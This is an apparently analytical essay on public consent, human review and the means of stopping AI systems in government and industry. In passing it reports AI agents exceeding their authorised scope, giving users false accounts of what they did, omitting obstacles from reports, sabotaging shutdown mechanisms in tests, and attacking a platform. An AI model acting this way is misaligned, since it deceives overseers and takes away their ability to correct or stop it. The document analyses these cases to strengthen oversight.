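The system also has to recognise these cases. Suppose it spots 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It refers 900 unforeseen cases and 9,990 ordinary ones, a total of 10,890, so only about one referral in twelve needs attention. At ten cases a day, checking them would take one person 1,089 working days, or about five people for a year. The other 100 unforeseen cases go through unnoticed. An agency could reduce the staff needed by flagging fewer cases, but it would miss more of the ones that nobody authorised.

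The people who write a mandate can specify in advance what the system should do in cases they did not foresee. The best general instruction is to take whichever course is easiest to undo, then refer the case to a person who can decide it, though human sign-off has its own problems. For a benefit, this usually means that the agency keeps paying while someone reviews the case. The agency should also publish its decision so that legislators can amend the rule to cover similar cases. Some researchers would instead have an AI system work out what the public would have wanted, but the public would not have consented to the result even if the system guessed well.

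Sometimes no option is reversible. If a music festival has put up tents in one of the eleven fields and the river is rising, opening the gates endangers the campers, but keeping the gates shut floods the town. People can at least agree on priorities beforehand, such as putting lives before property. This is weaker consent than agreeing to flood a particular field, and is similar to giving a relative power of attorney, but it is still consent if people knew the priorities would apply to unforeseen situations.

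### Whether the agent stays within its mandate

Consent given in advance assumes that the software does only what people authorised. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* distinguishes what a system is able to do from what it has a legitimate right to do. The two are easy to match for a gate, which can only open and shut, but an AI agent that can browse the internet, write programs and use other people's services can do much that nobody authorised.

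In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found problems of this kind. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times giving users a false account of what it had or had not done. For advance authorisation, this deception is as serious as acting without permission, because reviewing a model's actions depends on an accurate record of them.

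In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wants a model to stay "within scope" but also to avoid "laziness", meaning that it should not give up whenever a task becomes difficult. An assistant that asks about every step is of little use. But if it doesn't ask, the developer decides, in training, how far a user's instruction extends, and the user may find out only when the agent goes further than she meant.

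OpenAI's recent models show how much an agent can change after people have approved it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product. GPT-6 Astra never did. The next version was too unreliable to release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the replacement performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most such tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI deserves some credit for running these tests and holding back the unreliable version. But because the company was testing its own products, the results are better evidence that versions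 differ than of how safe any of them is.

An agency that approved "Astra" in September would have had a different agent by the end of November. Even if the software stays the same, *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who could supervise a system in one office may be unable to do so when an agency uses it on a larger scale or in another setting. HMRC's travel checks went wrong in this way when the rollout differed from the pilot. A mandate should therefore name the version and setting it covers, and state which changes end the approval.

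### Whether a person has to be present

A mandate can also reserve some decisions for people, but AI companies have so far made few commitments of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which important decisions the companies will leave to people however capable their agents become. Anthropic, for example, is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions in its AI research but has not said which ones.

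Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *The Non-Delegable Core* that some government functions must stay under human authority even if software would perform them better. Engin and colleagues develop the idea and give four tests. A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs a moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must then take part in making the decision, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the results later is not enough.

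Some argue that authority has to pass from the public, through a chain of authorisation, to someone who can bear responsibility for using it. They don't claim that people judge better than machines. If the last link is software, nobody is responsible for how the authority is used. Adding a second AI system to check the first lengthens the chain without putting a responsible person at the end. More accurate software makes the problem worse, because officials find it harder to justify overruling a system that is nearly always right.

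On the opposing view, if people write the rules and software applies them faithfully, the decisions are still theirs, much as a person who sets up a standing order has decided to make each payment. Engin and colleagues reply that core decisions are exactly the ones for which rules written in advance are inadequate. If a rule does not settle a case, the people who wrote it cannot have decided that case.

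Britain charges a £100 penalty for filing a tax return late. The deadline and the amount are public, a computer can check when the return arrived, and a taxpayer with a reasonable excuse can appeal and get the money back. In 2017 a tax tribunal cancelled a company's late-filing penalty because a computer had imposed it and the law gave that task to an officer. Parliament responded in 2020 by letting HMRC use computers for anything an officer could do, and backdated the change. Having an officer look at each late return would have added almost nothing except delay, so it seems to be enough that people wrote the rule. Yet a penalty is coercive, and a literal reading of the four tests would put it in the core. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary to specialists in each field, who would need to define the core more narrowly than that reading does.

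A much harder case would be a law that let software order a child's immediate removal from her home whenever it estimated a risk of serious harm above 30%. Defenders could argue that legislators had debated the figure and that software would apply it more evenly than overworked social workers do. Engin and colleagues accept that software can be more consistent. But suppose the risk came from the mother's violent partner, whom the police arrested an hour ago. Legislators may never have considered this situation, and taking a child from her mother can do harm that no appeal undoes. Somebody has to be able to see that the rule does not fit, and a social worker on call could decide within the hour if the public paid for one.

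In the second case, Engin and Hand's conclusion is better than their main argument for it. In older governments, as Engin and colleagues describe them, a minister answered to parliament for every decision made under her authority, including thousands she never saw. So a person can be accountable for a decision without being present when it is made. Being present gives them the chance to depart from a rule before it does harm, but only if they have what *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes as the competence and authority to override the software.

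Engin and colleagues also cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government gradually removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case only partly supports their argument, because the scheme often estimated a person's fortnightly income by averaging a whole year's, and that method was itself unlawful. Human reviewers might have caught many of the errors, but they would have made the same errors if they had applied the method faithfully.

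Judging from these cases, it is enough for people to have written the rule when it clearly settles the matter and an appeal can correct a mistake. A person needs to be present when the rule may not fit and nobody can undo the result. That person's presence still does not supply consent. The mother has not agreed to a decision just because a social worker made it, and the public's agreement has to come from the law that gave the social worker her power.

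### Keeping a mandate current

People who gave a mandate years ago may have changed their minds, or may no longer be the people it affects. An expiry date requires a new decision only if the power really ends, and often it doesn't. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission amend certain parts of the law for five years, then extends that power for another five unless Parliament or the member states' ministers object. In the United States, Congress sets end dates for many programmes but keeps funding them afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion of such spending for 2024.

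Voting on each renewal of a mandate is better than letting it continue without a vote, but renewal can become a habit. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, and kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century. Members who disliked parts of it had to weigh them against the risk of having no such law after another bombing. Reauthorisation gives people more of a choice if they can vote on each power separately and can see how the authority has used it.

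Dependence is harder to deal with. Suppose the floodgates work well for ten years. Builders put 2,000 houses on the low ground behind them, and the authority lets go of the engineers who operated the gates by hand. The farmers can still vote against renewal, but refusing would now put 2,000 families at risk, so nobody expects them to do it. Engin and colleagues argue that a decision that closes off later choices like this lacks full legitimacy, because the people bound by it had no part in making it. An expiry date preserves the farmers' ability to refuse only if the authority also keeps a fallback, for example by operating the gates by hand for one week every year and publishing the results.

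Narrow mandates avoid some of these problems. A mandate that covers eleven fields and one kind of flood leaves less to misinterpret, and people can reject it without losing everything else the authority does. But narrow mandates take more attention to review. A legislature with 50 of them, each lasting five years, has to consider ten renewals a year, and its members may read none of them properly. More cases will also fall outside the software's mandate, and each has to wait or go to a person.

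A fixed expiry date lets people reconsider a mandate if their opinions change, but the software may change many times before that date. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later. At that rate, a five-year mandate would outlast about two dozen versions. It makes more sense to keep the expiry date but also require fresh approval whenever a new version, a larger scale or a new use could change what the system does to people. Someone independent of the operator has to judge which changes are large enough, because an operator that wants to avoid a vote can call almost any change a routine update.

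## Human approval at the moment of action

A law that reserves a decision for a person works only if somebody is available when the decision is needed. For example, a social worker with the authority to remove a child from her home has to be on duty and not already busy with other families. Organisations usually give such people one of two roles. A person "in the loop" must approve each act before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and may intervene. Darapaneni and colleagues add a third role, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review overall results, which is roughly what a legislature does when it writes a mandate.

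Whether a person must approve an action or only monitor it matters most when she does nothing. If an engineer has to press a button before the floodgates open, she can refuse by waiting, and the gates stay shut even if she is asleep. If she only monitors software that opens them, they open while she sleeps, and to prevent a mistake she has to notice it and have a working way to stop the gates before the water reaches the fields.

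### What a reviewer needs

A person can click "approve" without deciding anything. Suppose a benefits agency's software proposes to stop a woman's payments and an official has to confirm it. The official needs information, including what the software did not have, such as the letter she sent last week. He needs time to read it and the competence to tell a good reason from a bad one. He must be free to refuse, and he hardly is if his manager counts refusals against him. He also needs a mandate from the people affected, normally through a law that gives his office its powers and sets the grounds for using them.

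A person who carefully reviews a machine's actions may still have no mandate from the people affected, which is easy to forget because careful review looks so much like consent. Darapaneni and colleagues describe two tests of whether a person controls an automated system. Tracking is whether the system responds to that person's reasons, and tracing is whether its behaviour leads back to someone who understood it and could influence it. A landlord whose AI agent writes to his tenants could pass both tests. The agent raises the rents because he wants it to, and he reads and approves every letter, but the tenants have not agreed to any of this.

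An operator's approval does not amount to public consent. Even if a senior official at HMRC had personally approved all 23,794 Child Benefit enquiries, the claimants would have had no say.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the software sends 120 requests an hour. A single reviewer has 30 seconds for each. If a sound judgment takes five minutes, one person can make 12 an hour, so the agency needs

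120 ÷ 12 = 10 reviewers

and all ten must work without a pause. If they spend only 45 minutes of each hour on reviews, it needs 14. A service that runs day and night has 168 hours a week to cover, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours each, which brings the total to about 59 people before anyone falls ill.

An agency with too few reviewers can let requests pile up, shorten the reviews, or approve some requests without reading them. The table shows how far the agency would have to take each measure if it used no other.

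| Reviewers | Time for each request if they read all 120 | Growth of the backlog per hour if each review takes five minutes | Share approved unread if there is no backlog and each review takes five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 108 | 90% |
| 5 | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 60 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 minutes | 24 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 0 | 0% |

With eight reviewers, 192 requests are waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. Clearing them would take the whole team two hours, and by the end of a five-day week the backlog would take ten hours.

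Shorter reviews are harder to notice than a backlog, because a list of approvals looks the same whether each took five minutes or 30 seconds. Approving unanswered requests by default moves the reviewer from in the loop to on the loop, often without an announcement. The agency could instead let unanswered requests lapse. That protects a family when the request is to stop a payment but harms them when it is to start one, so a mandate should specify what happens to unanswered requests for each kind of action.

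The best-known allegation of very short reviews comes from the war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said the army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants as targets. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot tell from these two accounts how long a typical review took.

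In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, a polemic whose central charge Israel rejects, Radeljić (2026) argues that the ethics of military AI should centre on the people it affects most. Those people have good reason to want longer reviews, but a longer review would not mean that they had consented. An intelligence officer acts for his own state, and people in the target area have given that state no mandate. They have to rely on the laws of war for protection.

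### A company that doubled its output

The evidence about reviewers of computer code is much better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there submit each change to the code as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it takes effect. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double their output within a year by using AI. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, and the total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

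The company ended up with some of each problem in the table. Reviews became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the number of pull requests grew faster, so the share receiving any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%, and by the end the company had begun to let software approve some changes by itself. Changes written by AI also took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than comparable changes by the same developers.

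However, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and soon after a change written by AI, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, but reversals and quick fixes are crude measures that miss faults which take months to appear. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not randomly assign developers to use it.

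These reviewers were in a better position than most officials because they were skilled and had the authority to reject what they read. Yet when their workload doubled, they responded mostly by approving more without comment.

Public code repositories show a similar pattern, at least for people who run many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this hardly changed over time. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. For "fleet operators", who run agents in bulk, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. How much code one person can produce therefore seems to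 affect review rates more than whether AI helped write it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people who did not own the code got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. An organisation that gave reviewers' time to the riskiest changes would examine non-owners' changes more closely than those of core members.

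### Automation bias

Reviewers with plenty of time may still accept bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check its advice less than they should. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Darapaneni and colleagues recount a 1999 flight experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

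Researchers measure automation bias strictly by recording a person's judgment before and after the advice and counting how often wrong advice overturns a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, recommends this method because it separates the bias from other mistakes. Emely Rosbach and colleagues used it in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), where 28 specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in images with and without AI. The AI made them more accurate overall but also produced an automation bias rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make them worse.

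Results from other fields on time pressure are mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*. A reviewer given five minutes has time to check the software's advice but may not do so. The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. An agency therefore encourages officials to approve if approval takes one click but refusal requires filling in a form.

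People also follow bad advice from other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tests whether machines are a special case, in an experiment that compares cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants decide whether each of ten aircraft is friendly or hostile. They then see advice, sometimes wrong, that is labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and may change their answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a similar experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore conceivably make reviewers more deferential, though the experiment did not test training.

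### Green's critique and the law since

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green argued that governments were relying on human oversight without evidence that it worked. His article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials kept their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight these policies required, and that the policies therefore gave a false sense of security and made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems.

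Green's evidence included a live facial recognition system in London, where police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges tended to err in the other direction, often overriding risk scores that favoured release and keeping defendants in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But Green also reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The evidence supports his view that a person's presence guarantees little, but it doesn't show that people can never oversee an algorithm well.

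Green proposed that agencies should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, including evidence that any human oversight improves decisions, and then obtain public review and approval. This process would provide a mandate that an individual reviewer cannot give.

Courts and legislators have since dealt with part of his complaint, that an agency could escape limits on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR's limits therefore still apply to such a score when a lender's employee merely passes on the result. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, but it also permits more such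 decisions than before.

The EU AI Act was still a proposal when Green wrote. *Article 14* of the final Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough to resist it. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

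These rules cover a reviewer's information, competence and, to some extent, freedom to refuse. They set no minimum time for a review and no ratio of reviewers to cases, and Article 26 lets organisations decide how to use their own resources. Telling people about a system is also not the same as asking for their permission.

Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check if they consider it disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to someone's detention. Article 26 has a stronger safeguard for police who search recordings for a particular suspect. With some exceptions, they need authorisation from a judge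 or an administrative authority outside the police, beforehand or within 48 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

Article 14 is among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If an agency installs benefits software in autumn 2027, it could use the software on claimants for almost three years before Article 14 requires that anyone be able to overrule it.

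### Reading fewer cases properly

An agency that cannot afford ten reviewers may do better to have its reviewers examine some requests closely than glance at them all. Suppose the agency has two reviewers for the same 120 requests an hour, and six of those requests are wrong. In this invented example, a one-minute glance catches 20% of errors and a five-minute review catches 80%.

If the two reviewers sign off on every request, they have a minute for each and catch 1.2 errors an hour. If they instead spend five minutes on each of 24 randomly chosen requests, they catch 0.96. If software sends them the 24 riskiest requests, and these include four of the six errors, they catch 3.2.

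In general, escalation catches more errors than universal sign-off if

share of errors escalated × 80% > 20%

so the software has to find only a quarter of the errors. Picking 24 requests at random would already find a fifth. But the result depends on how good a glance is. If it caught 60% of errors, universal sign-off would catch 3.6 an hour and escalation would still catch 3.2.

An agency can test its reviewers by planting errors. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Without such tests, the case for selective review rests mostly on arithmetic like this. Figures from He and colleagues give it some support, since developers did not reverse a larger share of changes when people reviewed a smaller share. They advise organisations to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A public agency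 should also publish that decision so that people can object to it, which they can't do if the agency promises that a person checks every case but reviewers only glance at them.

Escalation fails when the software does not recognise a risk. HMRC's travel data did not show that families in Northern Ireland had come home by road, so a risk score built on the same data would probably have missed them. Reviewing a random sample of the requests that the software did not escalate helps to find such failures. If reviewers read four of these an hour, they read 160 in a 40-hour week. In the example about 2% of those requests are wrong, so the sample would contain about three errors, and a few weeks of samples would show whether the software was missing a whole group. Someone independent of the operator should draw the sample. Sampling does very little for people whose cases are not picked, so irreversible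 actions should go to a reviewer whatever their risk score.

Protected dissent means people close to a decision can pause or challenge it without permission and without damaging their careers. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, but his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for "differing professional opinions" and forbids retaliation against staff who use it. A similar right at HMRC might have let an official object when the payroll check moved to the end of the process.

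Dissent takes time too. If 120 requests arrive an hour, reviewers hold one in a hundred, and each hold takes an hour of a senior official's time, the holds would occupy more than one senior official full-time. Reviewers can also be wrong or obstructive, so a hold should lapse after a day or two unless a second person supports it.

Even a reviewer who disagrees with the software works for the operator. A claimant usually knows more about her own case than the reviewer does or the software records. If she could put the decision on hold before her payments stopped, she would have some power to refuse it herself.

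## Stopping a system before the harm is irreversible

Once a system is already acting, people can refuse what it does only by stopping it. Some of the harm may be done by then, but a stop can still prevent the rest. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide to stop the system and carry out the stop, all before its main effects become irreversible. If R is the time until that point, the stop works when

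time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < R

This sum is usually much shorter than the public's deliberation time, D, because a few people or a program decide on everyone's behalf.

Suppose a council uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a fault makes the agent send money to the wrong accounts at £1,000 a second. The council could absorb a loss of £60,000, but a larger one would force it to close a day centre for good. R is therefore one minute. Staff take two minutes to notice the fault, five to decide what to do and one to cut off the agent's access to the bank. Stopping the agent takes eight minutes, and the council loses £480,000.

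Even if the staff decided instantly, they would need three minutes. The council will do better to lengthen R, which it can do in several ways.

| Arrangement | R | Money lost after eight minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 minute | £480,000 |
| Staged release, with the agent handling 10% of payments | 10 minutes | £48,000 |
| Staged release, with the agent handling 1% of payments | 100 minutes | £4,800 |
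| Spending limit of £50,000 a day | Not reached that day | £50,000 |
| Delayed settlement, with each payment held for an hour | 61 minutes | Nothing, if staff cancel the held payments |

The council could also have the agent take reversible steps wherever possible, such as archiving a supplier's records for a month instead of deleting them.

With staged release, the stop arrives in time when the agent handles 1% or 10% of payments, but much too late when it handles all of them. A successful stop during a pilot is therefore poor evidence that a stop will work after the rollout. The other safeguards have drawbacks too. An hour's hold delays honest suppliers, and the spending limit blocks a genuine bill for £80,000 until somebody approves it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes that the law require such delays for specified actions whose potential harm justifies them, except where waiting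 would itself be dangerous.

Detecting a fault can take longer than all the other steps in stopping it combined. If the fault begins on a Friday evening and nobody looks at the accounts until Monday, even the one-hour hold is useless. Software can monitor the accounts all weekend and may give some warning. Perez cites a test in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. But if each step takes two seconds, that is about seven seconds' warning, which is long enough for another program to respond but too short for a person.

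### The flash crash of 2010

Financial exchanges have the most experience of stopping machines that trade faster than people can think. On 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, a fund manager's algorithm began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

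The algorithm sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 a Chicago Mercantile Exchange program designed to interrupt runaway prices paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Drum (2010) quotes the official finding that prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. They then recovered, even though the algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

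Nobody can deliberate in five seconds, and Drum found it rather alarming that such a short pause could make such a difference. The pause took effect so quickly because the exchange had decided beforehand when to halt trading. During the crash it needed almost no time to decide, and only had to detect the problem and stop. The pause gave other traders' software time to reset and buyers time to return. Prices might have recovered anyway, but the regulators' staffs concluded that the pause had helped.

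But it covered only one market. From about 2.45 buyers also disappeared for many individual shares, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The circuit breakers that could then halt the whole stock market were not triggered. According to the SEC, they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the Dow had fallen about 9% at its lowest point.

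Regulators have since made the circuit breakers more sensitive. They now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close, according to the SEC. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3.25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Individual shares have their own breakers, which pause trading for five minutes if a share's price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% breaker halted the whole market on four days.

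A person can read the news, telephone a colleague and change an order in fifteen minutes, but perhaps not in five seconds. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short if important news broke.

A halt gives people time to judge, but it doesn't reflect a judgment they have already made. Nobody asks savers whether trading should stop at 7%, and it resumes after 15 minutes whether or not anybody has decided that it should. Any public consent has to come from the way the thresholds became rules. That process was fairly open, since the exchanges tested the thresholds in a pilot and the SEC published a notice in July 2021 of the New York Stock Exchange's proposal to make them permanent. Anyone could comment, though few people outside finance would have known to. The circuit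 breakers are best described as a pause that a regulator authorised in advance on the public's behalf.

### What does not carry over from markets

An exchange can detect trouble from the price, which it tracks continuously, but no single number works as well for a system that assesses benefit claims. The share of claims it refuses might jump because the software is faulty or because a fraud ring has been caught. An agency could still set a threshold and, for example, pause all suspensions if more than a fifth of claimants appeal successfully, but appeals take weeks to arrive.

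Stock exchanges can halt all trading in a share together, but an AI agent may run on several companies' computers. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the computer chips and the power supply. A stop at any of them can be incomplete. If a company switches off the model, instructions the model has already issued may still go through, and emails already sent can't be recalled. Cutting the power instead wouldn't recall those emails either, and it may destroy the records the company needs to find out what happened.

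Pausing a market is also fairly safe because people still own their shares, although someone who urgently needs cash may suffer. Stopping a chemical plant can be dangerous because the running process may be keeping heat and pressure under control. Perez also describes the 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters putting out a fire on a parked oil train shut down its locomotive, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. An AI system that controls a hospital's oxygen supply would likewise need a safe shutdown sequence and something to take its place.

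AI models have sometimes resisted being switched off, whereas trading algorithms do not usually try to defeat a circuit breaker. Perez cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These tests were artificial, and another study with more realistic scenarios found a resistance rate of about 16%. Neither figure measures how often models resist in ordinary use, but both are a good reason to put the switch where the agent cannot reach it, for example by letting the bank cancel its access, rather than rely on telling it to stop.

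### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez also tried to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two AI models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, apply the rules separately to the other 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements personally or by a procedure fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

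In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Apologies and later withdrawals did not count as stops. In one case, a security robot collided with a small child in a shopping mall, then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but the child had already been scraped and bruised. Something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents, but only 32 of those stops came from a built-in cut-off. The rest came from companies, infrastructure providers, regulators and courts.

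Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that carried on. In 340 cases, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, the means to stop it could have existed but did not. In 506 of these, the operator could have switched the system off, but nobody had the legal authority to make it do so. American courts, for example, used software called COMPAS for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias and challenged it in court, but no institution had the job of suspending it. In the remaining 126 cases, the technical means were missing. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and no legal power would have enabled a regulator to stop it in time.

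The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule, which counted deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as legal gaps because victims mainly lacked a way to compel platforms to remove it. But Perez accepts that no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand, so one could also call the gap technical. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, there would be 257 legal gaps and 375 technical ones, which would reverse the main finding.

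The pattern is also very different for physical harms, where the missing element was technical in 51 of 64 cases, and for AI agents (including self-driving cars), where it was technical in 30 of 35. These counts are small, but they matter more here than the overall total because such systems are the most likely to act before anyone can object. Giving a regulator the power to stop them will achieve little until they have a working stop mechanism.

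The 80% figure comes from a database of reported incidents, so it doesn't estimate how often people fail to stop harmful AI in general. A stop that prevents harm is unlikely to make the news. The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

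### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had to stop an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they were, according to Perez and to OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | AI agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that agents it was testing were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
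| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent investigation |

Hugging Face could stop the attack because it controlled its own computers and did not need anyone's permission to defend them. But only OpenAI could switch off the agents, and it did not trace the attack to them until a week after the attack had ended. Early accounts described a single system that had gone astray, and the public did not learn until late August that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI's training pauses also came after the attack, so they could only help prevent another one.

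The proposed LUMINA-30 test is meant for cases in which an organisation has formal control over a system but may not be able to use that control in time. LUMINA-30's *Formal Oversight and Effective Refusal* asks whether "effective human refusal" was still possible before irreversible consequences occurred. The framework is self-published, untested and, by its own description, non-binding, but its question is a good one to ask of an organisation that offers approvals and logs as proof of control.

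The answer for Hugging Face depends on who is refusing. The company's security staff could refuse on its behalf. OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents but did not know that it needed to. The developers who kept their work on the platform had no say during the attack. Anyone using the test would therefore have to name the people refusing and the consequences they wanted to prevent. It would also be better to measure the times in the stopping condition than to record only whether it was met, since a stop with two seconds to spare may fail next time.

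### Courts and regulators

People who cannot stop a system themselves can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. A judge can grant a temporary one before trial, sometimes within hours. Perez describes an English case in which a woman's intimate photographs were spreading online after she lost her phone. The court issued an order against "persons unknown", so she did not have to identify the people spreading them first. An injunction can be worthwhile even when part of the harm is irreversible. In a later case, the UK Supreme Court kept one in force although foreign newspapers and websites had already published the story, because further publication would cause fresh distress.

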